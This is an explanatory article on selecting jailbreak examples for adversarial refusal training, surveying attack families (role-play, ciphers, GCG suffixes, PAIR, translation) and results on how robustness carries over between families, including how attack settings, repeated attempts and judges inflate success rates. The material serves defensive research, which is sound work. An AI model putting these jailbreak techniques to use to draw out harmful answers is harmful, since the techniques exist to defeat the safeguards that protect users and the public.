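# Choosing which adversarial examples to train on for the broadest refusal robustness

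## Refusal training and the problem of choosing attacks

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests, such as those for instructions on building a weapon, while still answering ordinary ones. It comes late in development, after the model has learned to predict text from very large collections of writing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on safety methods, describes two kinds of data for this training. A demonstration pairs a harmful request with a refusal, which the model learns to imitate. A preference pair contains a harmless and a harmful response to the same request, and training shifts the model toward the harmless one. Developers mix this data with examples of helpful answers because a model that refused every request would be harmless but useless.

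Shah and colleagues cite evidence that most of the effect of refusal training lies in the first few words of the response, which may be part of why a change of wording can undo it. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. For example, a model might decline to explain how to get into a neighbour's flat without a key, but give the same information when the user asks for a scene from a novel in which a retired burglar tells his nephew, step by step, how he used to get into flats like that one. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes jailbreaking as a failure of invariance, in which changing the surface of the prompt but not its intent moves the model away from refusal.

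Jailbreaks that use the same technique form a jailbreak family. Techniques include role-play, translating the request into another language, writing it in a cipher, hiding it in a mathematics puzzle, and placing it after a long series of examples in which an assistant complies. Another technique is to add an optimized suffix, a string of tokens that makes refusal less likely when it follows the request. Algorithms such as GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) use the model's gradients to search for these suffixes, which are often gibberish to people.

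The large machine learning literature on adversarial examples that predates jailbreaks is mostly about inputs altered to make a classifier mislabel them. *Jailbroken* (2023) points out that jailbreaks instead draw out an unsafe capability, and that people can usually read them and can often build them independently of any particular request. Such techniques can be combined with many different requests, so the number of jailbreaks is very large. A thousand harmful requests, fifty techniques and twenty wordings of each technique give a million prompts.

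The standard defence is adversarial training, which Shah and colleagues describe as repeatedly searching for inputs on which the model misbehaves and training it to behave correctly on them. For jailbreaks, this means pairing each attack prompt with a safe response, which can be very simple. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) pairs every harmful prompt with one of twenty stock refusals, drawn at random, and uses two harmless prompts for every harmful one. Another option is to train the model to refuse the jailbreak in the same words it already uses to refuse the plain request. Shah and colleagues do not expect adversarial training to be enough on its own, and they note that robustness for image classifiers remains largely unsolved after a decade of work and more than 9,000 papers. A better choice of attacks should therefore give more protection for the same amount of training, but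 probably not immunity.

### The selection problem

Let P be the candidate pool, meaning all the attack prompts a developer could train on, and let B be the budget, the number of them that the developer can afford to use. The developer picks a subset S, trains on it, and then attacks the resulting model with m held-out families, which are jailbreak families kept out of training and used only for testing. Each family i yields an attack success rate, ASRᵢ(S), the share of its attacks that draw a harmful response according to a judge, which is a model or classifier that reads the response and decides. The developer also measures over-refusal, O(S), the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. The problem is then

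$$\min_{S \subseteq P,\ |S| \le B} \; F\big(\mathrm{ASR}_1(S), \dots, \mathrm{ASR}_m(S)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad O(S) \le \tau$$

where F condenses the m rates into one number and τ is the highest over-refusal the developer will accept.

Without the limit τ, a useless model can solve the problem, and ordinary training can produce one. In *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model Llama-3.1 on 60 harmful and 60 harmless prompts as a comparison for their own defence. The model then rejected 97% of attacks, up from 87%. But it also refused 94% of harmless prompts that look alarming, up from 8%, and its score on MMLU, a knowledge test with four options per question, fell from 53 to 24, about what guessing yields. Attack success rates alone would have shown an improvement, even though the training had largely broken the model.

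Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) pose a closely related problem in *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*. They choose k attack types from a set of n to maximize a utility. In one experiment, this utility is a weighted sum of robustness (0.8) and avoidance of over-refusal (0.2), so high robustness can offset frequent over-refusal. A model that refused every prompt would score 0.8, while defences built from random pairs of attack types averaged 0.62. A fixed limit on over-refusal would exclude a model that refuses everything, which is a reason to prefer a limit to a weighted sum.

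Their work also shows why scoring each attack separately and picking the highest scorers cannot solve the problem. Two attacks that exploit the same weakness are partly redundant, and two low-scoring ones may complement each other, so the value of an attack depends on what else is in S. Trying every subset soon becomes impractical. There are 210 ways to choose four attack types out of ten, and each requires building and testing a defence. For 1,000 prompts out of 10,000, the number of combinations has about 1,400 digits.

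There is also little evidence for the most obvious shortcut, picking the attacks that succeed most often. Zhou and colleagues ranked ten attack types by their success against an undefended Llama-3-8B, and again by their usefulness as examples for a defence. The rank correlation was 0.215, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Role-play never succeeded against the undefended model but was the second most useful type, whereas optimized suffixes succeeded 62% of the time and ranked seventh in usefulness. Ten types is a small sample, and the defence placed examples in the model's prompt rather than training on them, but the result is still a reason not to assume that the most successful attacks make the most useful examples.

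### Two readings of "broadest"

The function F still has to be chosen, and the choice can change which training set gives the broadest protection. Suppose one training set leaves attack success rates of 2%, 2% and 26% on three held-out families, and another leaves 12% on each. The first set is better if F is the mean (10% against 12%), but the second is better if F is the worst case (12% against 26%).

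The right reading depends on the attacker. The mean suits a population of users whose techniques are distributed roughly as they are in the test. It is irrelevant to an attacker who tries each family in turn and keeps whatever works, because that attacker will settle on the family at 26%.

Another weakness of the mean is that it depends on how the experimenter divides attacks into families. If the first of the three families were counted as five variants, each at 2%, the mean for the first training set would drop from 10% to about 5.4% with no change in the model. The worst case would stay the same, but it is a noisier measure. A rate of 26% measured on 100 prompts has a standard error of more than four points, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. A sensible report gives the rate for every family so that readers can apply either standard.

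### Three older ideas about choosing examples

Because researchers cannot solve this problem exactly, they have borrowed three rules of thumb. Two come from active learning, in which the learner picks the examples that a person will label, and one comes from work on the order in which a learner sees its examples.

Uncertainty sampling means choosing the examples on which the current model is least sure. The name comes from Lewis and Gale's *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (1994), which sorted newswire headlines by topic. Even the most common topic covered only about one headline in 200, so a random sample of a few hundred would have contained almost no relevant headlines. Their program fitted a classifier to the few labels it had, found the four headlines whose estimated probability of belonging to the topic was closest to 50%, obtained labels for them, and repeated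 the process. With fewer than 1,000 labels, the method mostly matched classifiers trained on 100,000 or more random headlines, and in the best cases it cut the labels needed by a factor of 500. Later work usually measures uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when a model spreads its probability evenly over the possible labels.

A core set is a small subset chosen so that every example in the pool lies close to a chosen one. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, applied the idea to active learning for image classifiers. Adding one example barely changes a deep network, so they had to select images in large batches. Uncertainty sampling then did worse than random choice, because the uncertain images resembled one another and left much of the data uncovered. Sener and Savarese instead minimized the greatest distance from any image in the pool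 to its nearest selected neighbour, starting from a simple procedure that repeatedly adds the farthest remaining point. Their method beat both random choice and uncertainty sampling on three image-classification tasks.

A curriculum is an ordering of the training examples by difficulty, usually from easy to hard. In *Curriculum Learning*, Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009) trained a network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart, starting with only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. The network did best when it spent half of its training time on these easy shapes. It did worse when it saw both sets mixed together from the start, so the extra examples do not explain the gain. According to the survey *Curriculum Learning* by Soviany, Ionescu and colleagues (2021), every curriculum needs a way to rank examples by difficulty and a pacing function that determines when the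 harder ones are introduced. The competence schedules now used in safety training are one kind of pacing function. Later results have been mixed, and *Statistical Measures For Defining Curriculum Scoring Function* (2021) cites work in which starting with the hardest examples hurt and other work in which it helped. A curriculum in the strict sense ends up using the whole training set, so it changes the order of the examples in S but not which examples S contains.

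### What refusal training changes

Lewis and Gale wanted to save human labour, because someone had to read each headline before the classifier could learn from it. Some safety work still has that shape. Hassan, Sicilia and Alikhani (2024), in *Active Learning for Robust and Representative LLM Generation in Safety-Critical Scenarios*, drew on about 14,000 Reddit posts to train classifiers that separate talk of self-harm from requests for legal advice and four other categories. Nobody knew a post's category until an annotator had read it. When a developer builds jailbreaks out of requests already known to be harmful, by contrast, the right response is known in advance, and any of twenty stock refusals will serve. (Prompts taken from real traffic, or requests with both good and bad uses, do still need a judgement.)

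The original case for uncertainty sampling is weaker in refusal training. Lewis and Gale compared the method to training on misclassified examples, except that when labels are missing, the classifier must be used to guess which examples it gets wrong. A developer with a pool of known jailbreaks doesn't have to guess, because they can run each prompt through the model and have a judge read the response.

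Computation limits how attacks can be produced and selected. GCG runs a gradient search to produce attacks, and PAIR, another automated method, has one language model repeatedly rewrite a request based on the target model's replies. A prompt's harmful rate is the share of the model's sampled responses to it that a judge calls harmful. Estimating this rate from 20 samples per prompt for a pool of 10,000 prompts takes 200,000 responses and as many verdicts. Each comparison between subsets also requires another round of training. Zhou and colleagues fitted a model to predict how useful a combination of their ten attack types would be for adversarial training, and needed the results of roughly 200 combinations before its predictions stopped improving much. A selection rule that uses this much computation should be compared with random selection that can use the same amount of computation on more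 prompts.

Tolerance for over-refusal may be the scarcest resource. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes over-refusal as refusal that generalizes beyond harmful prompts and suppresses answers to harmless ones. The harmless prompts affected tend to resemble the attacks used in training. The model trained in *CHASE* (2026) wrongly refused harmless prompts mainly when they involved fiction, role-play or games, which are also the dominant framings in jailbreaks. Each role-play attack added to S can therefore use up part of τ. Including harmless role-play prompts in the training set may recover some of it, but they also take training time.

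The older methods' guarantees also don't extend to held-out families. Sener and Savarese prove that a model's average error over the pool stays small if the chosen examples cover the pool closely, given some smoothness assumptions and zero error on the chosen examples. This result helps at test time only because they assume that future images come from the same distribution as the pool. A held-out family violates that assumption by design. Its prompts may lie far from everything in P, in which case even perfect coverage of the pool guarantees nothing about them.

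### How new is the test?

Tests on "unseen" attacks differ a good deal in what was unseen. In the mildest version, only the prompts are new, and they come from the same source as the training data. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* trains on 100 harmful requests with jailbroken versions made by PAIR, and tests on 100 different requests in the same format. A model can do well on such a test partly by learning patterns specific to that source. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) measured how much this can inflate results, using classifiers that detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activations. It scored them by AUC, the chance, in percent, that a classifier ranks a random attack above a random harmless prompt. Across 18 datasets, AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 points higher when classifiers were tested the usual way, on held-back prompts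 from the training datasets, than when they were tested on a dataset left out entirely. A separate classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Refusal-trained models could learn the same kind of shortcut, though the gap for them may be larger or smaller.

A harder test uses a new attack-generating method. Obidov and colleagues trained their defence on plain harmful requests, jailbreaks written by people, and GCG suffixes, then tested it on nine attack types, six of them absent from training. Several of those six are closely related to GCG. They search differently but also produce an optimized string of tokens, so the six methods represent fewer than six new families of attack.

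The hardest of these tests uses a new family of attacks, one whose technique appears in no training prompt. For example, a developer might train on role-play and suffixes and test on ciphers. The boundaries between families are partly a matter of judgement. A request written as a screenplay could count as role-play or as a separate family, and readers can decide only if the experimenters list what they trained on. According to *CHASE*, earlier adversarial training mostly stayed within a single family. R2D2, a well-known example, was both trained and evaluated on GCG attacks.

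Any experiment on selection needs a random baseline, a model trained on the same number of prompts drawn at random from the same pool. Everything else should stay fixed, as in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, where the selected and random sets share the same stock refusals and the same ratio of harmless prompts. One random draw is too few, and even five can leave a result unclear. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, random pairs of attack types averaged 0.62 and random sets of four averaged 0.53, each over five draws. The drop may be chance, or the larger sets may really have done worse.

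Readers can then ask how the test attacks were new and what happened to over-refusal. The harmless prompts used to measure over-refusal need to resemble attacks, or the test will miss the increase. With the defence that Obidov and colleagues propose, trained on 120 prompts, Llama-3.1 still answered 98% of ordinary instructions, against 99% before, but its refusals of harmless prompts with alarming wording rose from 7.6% to 14%.

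## Training on some jailbreak families and testing on others

Careful selection helps only if the choice of training jailbreaks affects how robust the model becomes. If training on any one jailbreak family protected a model against all the others, a developer could use whichever was easiest to produce. If training on a family protected only against that family, the training set would have to include every family that attackers might use, and no selection rule could make up for a missing one. Experiments that train on some families and test on others show where refusal training lies between these extremes before any selection method is applied.

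### Leaving out a family or a dataset

The systematic way to run such an experiment is leave-one-family-out testing. The experimenter sorts the candidate pool into K jailbreak families, sets one aside, and trains on the other K − 1. Decisions such as when to stop training may use only those K − 1 families. The experimenter then attacks the trained model with the held-out family and records the ASR and the over-refusal rate. The experimenter repeats this, starting from the original model each time, until each family has been held out once. With ten families, comparing one selection rule with five random baselines takes 60 training runs. The refusal experiments below need fewer runs because they use a fixed set of unseen attacks.

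Leave-one-dataset-out testing follows the same steps with datasets in place of families. If 𝒟 is the collection of datasets and f is a model trained on all of them except Dᵢ, the score for Dᵢ is

$$\mathrm{LODO}_i = \mathrm{Metric}\big(f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i},\; D_i\big)$$

The two tests can give different results because prompts from different datasets vary in formatting, length and subject matter, even when they use the same techniques. A familiar technique may therefore be hard to recognize in an unfamiliar dataset.

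*When Benchmarks Lie* found that malicious-prompt classifiers did worse on datasets left out of training than in ordinary five-fold cross-validation. Cross-validation shuffles all the prompts together, splits them into five parts, and tests on each part after training on the other four, so every dataset appears in both the training and test data. A classifier using activations from Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 99.6 in cross-validation and 91.2 on left-out datasets. With the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B, the AUC dropped from 99.8 to 82.9.

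Dataset shortcuts are a plausible reason for the gap. Of the 17 datasets in the test, six contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts, so any feature that identifies one of these datasets also predicts the label. For example, one of the harmless datasets consists of Enron emails. A classifier could learn to label anything formatted as an email harmless, and this would improve its cross-validation score because the test split contains more Enron emails. But another dataset consists of attacks written as emails, and the classifier would mislabel those when that dataset is left out of training.

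To look for such shortcuts, *When Benchmarks Lie* breaks the activations into features that are easier to interpret and checks how much weight each one keeps when a dataset leaves the training data:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Here wⱼ is the weight of feature j in the full classifier, and the numerator is its weight without dataset i. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 lost more than half their weight or changed sign when a single dataset was left out. One feature that was much more active on attacks than on harmless prompts kept only 3% of its weight.

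However, deleting those 14 features barely changed the AUC because other features took their place, and the paper does not claim that the 14 cause the gap. In a second experiment, removing the 16 directions in activation space that best identify the dataset lowered accuracy on left-out datasets by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The signals that identify a prompt's source seem to overlap with those that identify malicious prompts, which would make the shortcuts hard to remove. None of the seven standard remedies in the paper closed the gap.

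The paper also held out whole categories of attack from training. Holding out both dedicated jailbreak datasets together, instead of one at a time, lowered accuracy on them only from 70.8% to 69.8%. Some of the remaining datasets also contain jailbreaks, so the techniques may not have been entirely new to the classifier. For the two datasets of plain harmful requests, accuracy fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. These two are very similar, and training on one had evidently helped the classifier with the other. Holding out one family is therefore a weak test if a very similar one stays in the training data.

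### Training on one family at a time

These classifiers had to learn from their training data what counts as an attack. A chat model that already refuses plain harmful requests has some of this knowledge from the start, so it may need less training to cover a new family. Obidov and colleagues tested this with their defence, AttentionSwitch, on five chat models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They trained one version on 15 plain harmful requests, another on 15 jailbreaks written by people, and a third on 15 requests with GCG suffixes, adding 15 harmless prompts each time. A fourth version used five prompts of each harmful kind. They tested each version on 235 new prompts from each of nine attack types, including plain harmful requests.

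The table gives the percentage of attacks that the models rejected and, in the last column, the percentage of harmless but alarming-looking prompts that they refused. All figures are averages over the five models.

| Harmful prompts in training | All nine types | Human-written jailbreaks | GCG | PAIR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (undefended) | 71.21 | 57.19 | 69.53 | 48.93 | 8.64 |
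| Plain requests only | 96.44 | 94.38 | 95.58 | 93.79 | 10.32 |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.32 | 98.89 | 97.53 | 98.47 | 11.12 |
| GCG suffixes only | 97.18 | 93.70 | 98.13 | 92.25 | 11.44 |
| Five of each | 96.58 | 88.68 | 97.62 | 92.26 | 10.08 |

Most of the robustness carried over. Training on the plain requests, which contain no jailbreaks, did almost as well overall as training on the mixture. An experiment on selecting jailbreaks should therefore include a model trained only on plain harmful requests, alongside the random baseline, because a developer doesn't need selected jailbreaks if they work no better than plain requests.

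The remaining failures still depended on the training family. PAIR attacks, which were not in any of the training sets, succeeded 1.5% of the time after training on human-written jailbreaks, 6.2% after plain requests, and 7.8% after GCG suffixes. Of the three, human-written jailbreaks are probably the most similar to PAIR attacks, since both are readable prompts that give a pretext for the request.

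Models trained on the mixture rejected fewer human-written jailbreaks than models trained on plain requests, even though the mixture included five such jailbreaks. DeepSeek and OpenChat account for the shortfall, with rejection rates of about 73% and 74%. With only five prompts of each kind, the result may depend heavily on which five were chosen. Obidov and colleagues repeated the mixed training with three random seeds and got nearly the same overall average, 96.74%, but they report no repeat with different prompts. With 60 harmful prompts in the mixture instead of 15, the models rejected about 98% of human-written jailbreaks.

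Small differences in the table are weak evidence that one training set is better than another. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 96% of a sample of responses to harmful prompts, so its errors could reorder training sets that are a point or two apart. Over-refusal rose by similar amounts in every version, and 250 test prompts per model are too few to tell which training set increased it the most.

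The kind of defence matters here too. AttentionSwitch leaves all of the model's weights unchanged. It acts on attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, and selects 20% of them. For each selected head, it multiplies the output by

$$\alpha = \exp\!\left[\log 5 \cdot \tanh\!\left(\frac{\tilde{q}^{\top} w}{\sqrt{d}} + b\right)\right]$$

where q̃ is the head's normalized query vector (which represents what the head is looking for), d is that vector's length, and w and b are learned. The multiplier always lies between 1/5 and 5. Training can thus turn a head up or down at each position in the prompt, but it cannot change the direction of the head's output. The target responses are also refusals that the undefended model already gives. With so little freedom, the defence probably works by strengthening refusal behaviour that the model already has, and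 that could help against many families at once.

Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight, so the model has more capacity to memorize the surface features of one jailbreak family. Obidov and colleagues did not repeat the family comparison with fine-tuning. The results would have been hard to interpret at this scale, because models fine-tuned on the mixture answered only 24.64% of ordinary instructions on average.

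The nine attack types were also fixed in advance. In a separate test, Obidov and colleagues reran GCG and PAIR directly against models defended with plain requests alone. Rejection fell from 95.6% to 88.9% for GCG and from 93.8% to 81.5% for PAIR, which means PAIR's success rate roughly tripled once it could adapt to the defence.

### Adding more families

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, fine-tuned models on much more data and tested whether adding jailbreak families helped. Their method, Answer-Then-Check, trains a model to summarize the answer it would give, check the summary against a safety policy, and then answer or refuse. The user sees only the final answer or refusal. The idea is that a jailbreak can disguise a harmful request, but the answer will usually reveal it.

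The full training set has 80,426 examples. About 63,000 are based on WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful and harmless prompts with and without jailbreak techniques. The other 17,000 or so come from three automated methods: PAIR, PAP (which rewrites requests using persuasion techniques), and GPTFuzzer (which varies jailbreak templates written by people). Slightly more than half of these are harmless prompts in the style of the attacks, which should help limit over-refusal.

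Cao and colleagues trained one model on the WildJailbreak part and another on the full set. They report that the full set gave better protection against TAP and ReNeLLM, two automated attacks that appear in neither training set. With Llama Guard as the judge, training Llama-3.1-8B on the full set reduced TAP's success rate from 58% to 15% and ReNeLLM's from 34% to 12%. Over-refusal, averaged over three tests, fell from 6.7% to 5.0%.

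The gain from the extra families has at least two other possible explanations. The full set is 27% larger, so some of the improvement could come from quantity. A cleaner comparison would keep the size at 63,000 and replace some of the WildJailbreak examples with the new ones. TAP also works much like PAIR but explores several branches of rewriting at once, so adding PAIR prompts may have brought the training data closer to the test. ReNeLLM, which places the rewritten request inside another scenario, is a better test of whether robustness carries over to new families, though it uses a language model for the rewriting, as PAIR and TAP do.

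The form of the training responses also mattered. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on all 262,000 WildJailbreak examples with ordinary responses let through 40% of TAP attacks and 32% of ReNeLLM attacks. Cao and colleagues report that Answer-Then-Check training on only the 63,000 examples did better across several attack methods. This advantage cannot come from training on more families, because both models were trained on WildJailbreak.

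In another experiment, Cao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on random subsets of 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 examples from the full set. They found that 500 examples gave protection comparable to the full set. They trained for 15 epochs on the small subsets and only two on the full set, but the 500-example model still processed far fewer examples in total, 7,500 compared with about 160,000.

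This result makes it less likely that size alone explains the advantage of 80,000 examples over 63,000, but does not rule that out. The experiment used plain requests, PAIR, PAP and a fixed story-within-a-story template called DeepInception, but not TAP or ReNeLLM. The result also does not show that variety is unimportant, because a random 500 would still include most of the families, with about 140 harmful jailbreaks, including roughly 25 from PAP and 21 from PAIR. A random subset came close to the full set on these attacks, which leaves little room for a better selection rule to improve the result, so researchers need harder tests to compare selection rules.

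### Carry-over in earlier classifiers

Before these experiments, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied how carry-over depends on model size. They mostly used classifiers, such as spam detectors, built from language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. In each round of adversarial training, they attacked the current model, added 200 attack prompts, whether or not they had succeeded, to a growing pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and from clean data.

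One of their attacks adds ten random tokens to the end of the text and tries again with new ones until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. Training on this attack lowered GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, but protected larger models less. Howe and colleagues suspect that simple defences are enough to lower the success rate against a small model from nearly 100%, whereas larger models need more sophisticated defences that training on random tokens does not teach. Protection from training on GCG carried over more easily, covering models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack that also adds a suffix.

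Moving the adversarial string, which would not usually count as a different attack, made a bigger difference than changing the algorithm. After training on GCG strings at the end of the text, large models kept most of their robustness when the string appeared 90% of the way through, while small models kept less. When it appeared at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. Howe and colleagues ran the test at the beginning only once per model because it took so much compute, but the failure occurred at every size.

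The later results from AttentionSwitch look much better. Training on suffixes alone protected chat models against PAIR and human-written jailbreaks, which differ from a suffix far more than a string at the start of a text does. A likely reason for the better results is that a chat model can fall back on refusal behaviour it learned earlier, while a spam detector has to learn to ignore the adversarial string. The five models are too few, and differ in too many other ways, to show whether size still matters.

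### Shared internal representations

If chat models do fall back on existing refusal behaviour, different jailbreaks may have to interfere with the same internal representations, the activation patterns that encode a prompt. For example, role-play and gibberish suffixes might both weaken the same signal that normally leads to refusal. Training that protects this signal from role-play would then also help against suffixes.

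The best evidence in this area concerns transfer between models. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, applied 33 jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests and sampled ten responses to each prompt from 20 open models. They scored a jailbreak's strength on one model by its average response and its success on another by its most harmful response. To compare the models themselves, they used 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others with the most similar activations and joined the prompt to them in a graph G. The similarity of two models is the share of these links that they have in common:

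$$m = \frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}$$

Whenever two models were very similar, a jailbreak's strength on one was a good predictor of its success on the other. Results varied for less similar pairs, some of which also shared many jailbreaks. To make models more similar, Angell and colleagues then trained one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, mixing in a few of the imitator's own refusals to preserve its safety training. Jailbreaks designed for the imitator then worked better on the model it imitated. The imitator was not trained on the other model's responses to harmful requests, which suggests that jailbreaks exploit something in how models represent text generally, beyond the details of their safety training.

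This is only indirect support for carry-over between families. Two similar models could share 33 separate weaknesses, one for each technique, and the results would look the same. AttentionSwitch gives more direct evidence, showing that adjusting a fifth of a model's attention heads, using one kind of prompt, protects against several kinds of attack. Across repeated training runs on the mixture, 71% to 79% of the selected heads were the same, compared with 20% expected by chance. The evidence would be stronger if plain requests and suffixes led to the same heads, but Obidov and colleagues compared heads only across runs on the mixture.

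The classifier results are evidence against the idea that all attacks leave the same trace in a model's activations. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B caught 99% of the attacks in one unseen dataset, which hides instructions in the output of software tools, but only 43% of the harmful requests in another. The corresponding classifier built on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of the tool attacks. Attack families might share some representations and not others. Work on core sets has examined how 32 attack sources overlap in activation space, which is more direct evidence of what they share.

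### One attack, many success rates

Comparisons between families also depend on each attack's settings. PAIR, for instance, has three templates for the attacking model's instructions and an adjustable number of rewriting rounds. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tried nine combinations of these settings on 100 harmful requests. They also tried 36 versions of bijection learning, which teaches the model a code through examples and then asks the harmful question in that code. The union in the table is the share of requests for which at least one configuration succeeded.

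| Attack and target model | Best configuration | Mean | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

PAIR's success rate on Mistral-7B could be reported as 69% for the best setting, 40% for a typical one, or 88% for an attacker who tries them all. An experimenter who tests a held-out family with one weak setting may conclude that robustness carried over to that family only because the attack was weak.

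Maple and colleagues take the gap between the best configuration and the union as a sign that configurations succeed on different requests. Some of the gap comes just from making more attempts. With three rounds of rewriting, the three PAIR templates succeeded 53%, 55% and 69% of the time on Mistral-7B. If their successes were independent, at least one would succeed on about 93% of requests. The observed figure was 88%, so the templates overlap somewhat in the requests they break. Running the best template three times would show how much the other two add.

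All three of the best results for bijection learning come from a setting that leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so the "code" is ordinary English. On Mistral-7B, the best setting that changed any letters succeeded 28% of the time. An experimenter who used the 81% setting as the held-out cipher family would not be testing ciphers.

The choice of judge can affect the measured success rate even more than the settings do. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The attack succeeded 96.0% of the time when any response without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but only 2.7% of the time according to a language-model judge that also assessed whether the response was specific and convincing. One model simply translated the request back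 into English in 31 of its 50 reviewed responses.

The number of attempts can reverse a ranking. On the model Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues found that an attack based on repeated rewriting beat DeepInception by 32 points when it could collect up to 25 responses per request and DeepInception only one. It lost by 50 points when they limited both to five and cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

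$$1-(1-p)^K$$

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. Repetition can work even without a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2, 100 times each, and the language-model judge found at least one harmful response for half of them. A comparison between two training sets is fair only if the models trained on them are tested with the same number of attempts, the same settings and the same judge.

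## Uncertainty sampling for safety classifiers

Uncertainty sampling is easiest to apply to a safety classifier, a model that reads a prompt or a response and estimates the probability that it is harmful. Developers run these classifiers, also called detectors or guard models, alongside a chat model to block attacks that get past its refusal training. A chat model's uncertainty is harder to define because it produces text rather than a probability of harm. The results for classifiers are still relevant to refusal training, because in both cases the developer has to choose which adversarial examples to train on.

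### Entropy and calibration

For a prompt x, the entropy of the classifier's prediction, which Hassan and colleagues use to measure uncertainty, is

$$H(x) = -\sum_i P(y_i \mid x)\,\log_2 P(y_i \mid x)$$

Here P(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to label i, and the base-2 logarithm makes the unit a bit. A detector has only two labels, harmful with probability p and harmless with probability 1 − p, so the formula becomes

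$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A prompt with a score of 50% has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum, so uncertainty sampling chooses it first. Suppose attackers invent a new technique and the detector gives one of their prompts a score of 2%. Its entropy is 0.02 × 5.64 + 0.98 × 0.03, or about 0.14 bits. Uncertainty sampling will pass over this prompt in favour of anything with a score between 2% and 98%, even though it is the most important one to train on.

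Entropy is the average surprise of learning the true label, weighted by the detector's probabilities. Learning that the 2% prompt is an attack would carry 5.64 bits of surprise, but that outcome has a weight of only 0.02. If the detector is well calibrated, meaning that 2% of the prompts it scores at 2% are attacks, the low weight is correct, and an annotator would have to read about 50 such prompts to find one attack. But if the detector gives very low scores to a whole family of attacks, the weight is too low for those prompts.

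General overconfidence is a different and less serious problem. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examined nine guard models and found that several, including Llama Guard and WildGuard, made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence. On a set of jailbreaks, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% (F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful). But its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was 34.9%.

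Temperature scaling, a standard correction, divides the classifier's raw score by a constant before converting it to a probability. This can pull every probability toward 50%, but it never changes which of two prompts is closer to 50%, so uncertainty sampling selects the same prompts with or without it. Selection goes wrong when new attacks get more extreme scores than ordinary prompts, and dividing every score by the same constant can't fix that.

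### Finding rare topics

The case for uncertainty sampling is stronger when people have to label the text and harmful examples are as rare as the relevant headlines were for Lewis and Gale. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its moderation classifier. Only 0.04% of the user prompts OpenAI sampled involved self-harm. For labelling, it combined prompts chosen at random, prompts with high scores for a harmful category, and prompts with scores closest to 50%.

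This mixture found up to 22 times as many harmful examples in rare categories. The figure is for the whole mixture, so it does not show how much uncertainty sampling contributed. Of the mixture's three parts, only the random share is likely to pick up an attack with a score of 2%.

Hassan and colleagues compared the strategies separately. They first trained a BERT classifier, a small language model, on 150 labelled posts from their Reddit collection. They then built four training sets, adding 20 posts to each set in each of five rounds. The first set used random posts, the second used the posts with the highest entropy, the third used a core set, and the fourth used the most uncertain posts from each of several clusters of similar posts. After a person had labelled each post, GPT-3.5 wrote five variants of it, so each strategy produced 100 human labels and 500 generated examples.

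The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the six categories, which gives a rare category as much weight as a common one. In their text, Hassan and colleagues report that RoBERTa, the best of the five classifiers they trained, scored 66.0 with random posts, 68.2 with the most uncertain posts, 66.3 with the core set and 71.5 with clustering. Their full results differ slightly, with RoBERTa at 67.2 with random posts and another classifier at 66.0. By those results, clustering improves RoBERTa's score over random posts by 4.4 points, not 5.5.

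| Classifier | Random | Most uncertain | Core set | Most uncertain in each cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 67.2 | 68.2 | 66.3 | 71.6 |
| BERT, cased (used to choose the posts) | 63.7 | 63.2 | 66.1 | 66.3 |
| BERT, uncased | 66.0 | 65.4 | 66.5 | 65.6 |
| DistilBERT, cased | 57.5 | 63.9 | 63.4 | 65.1 |
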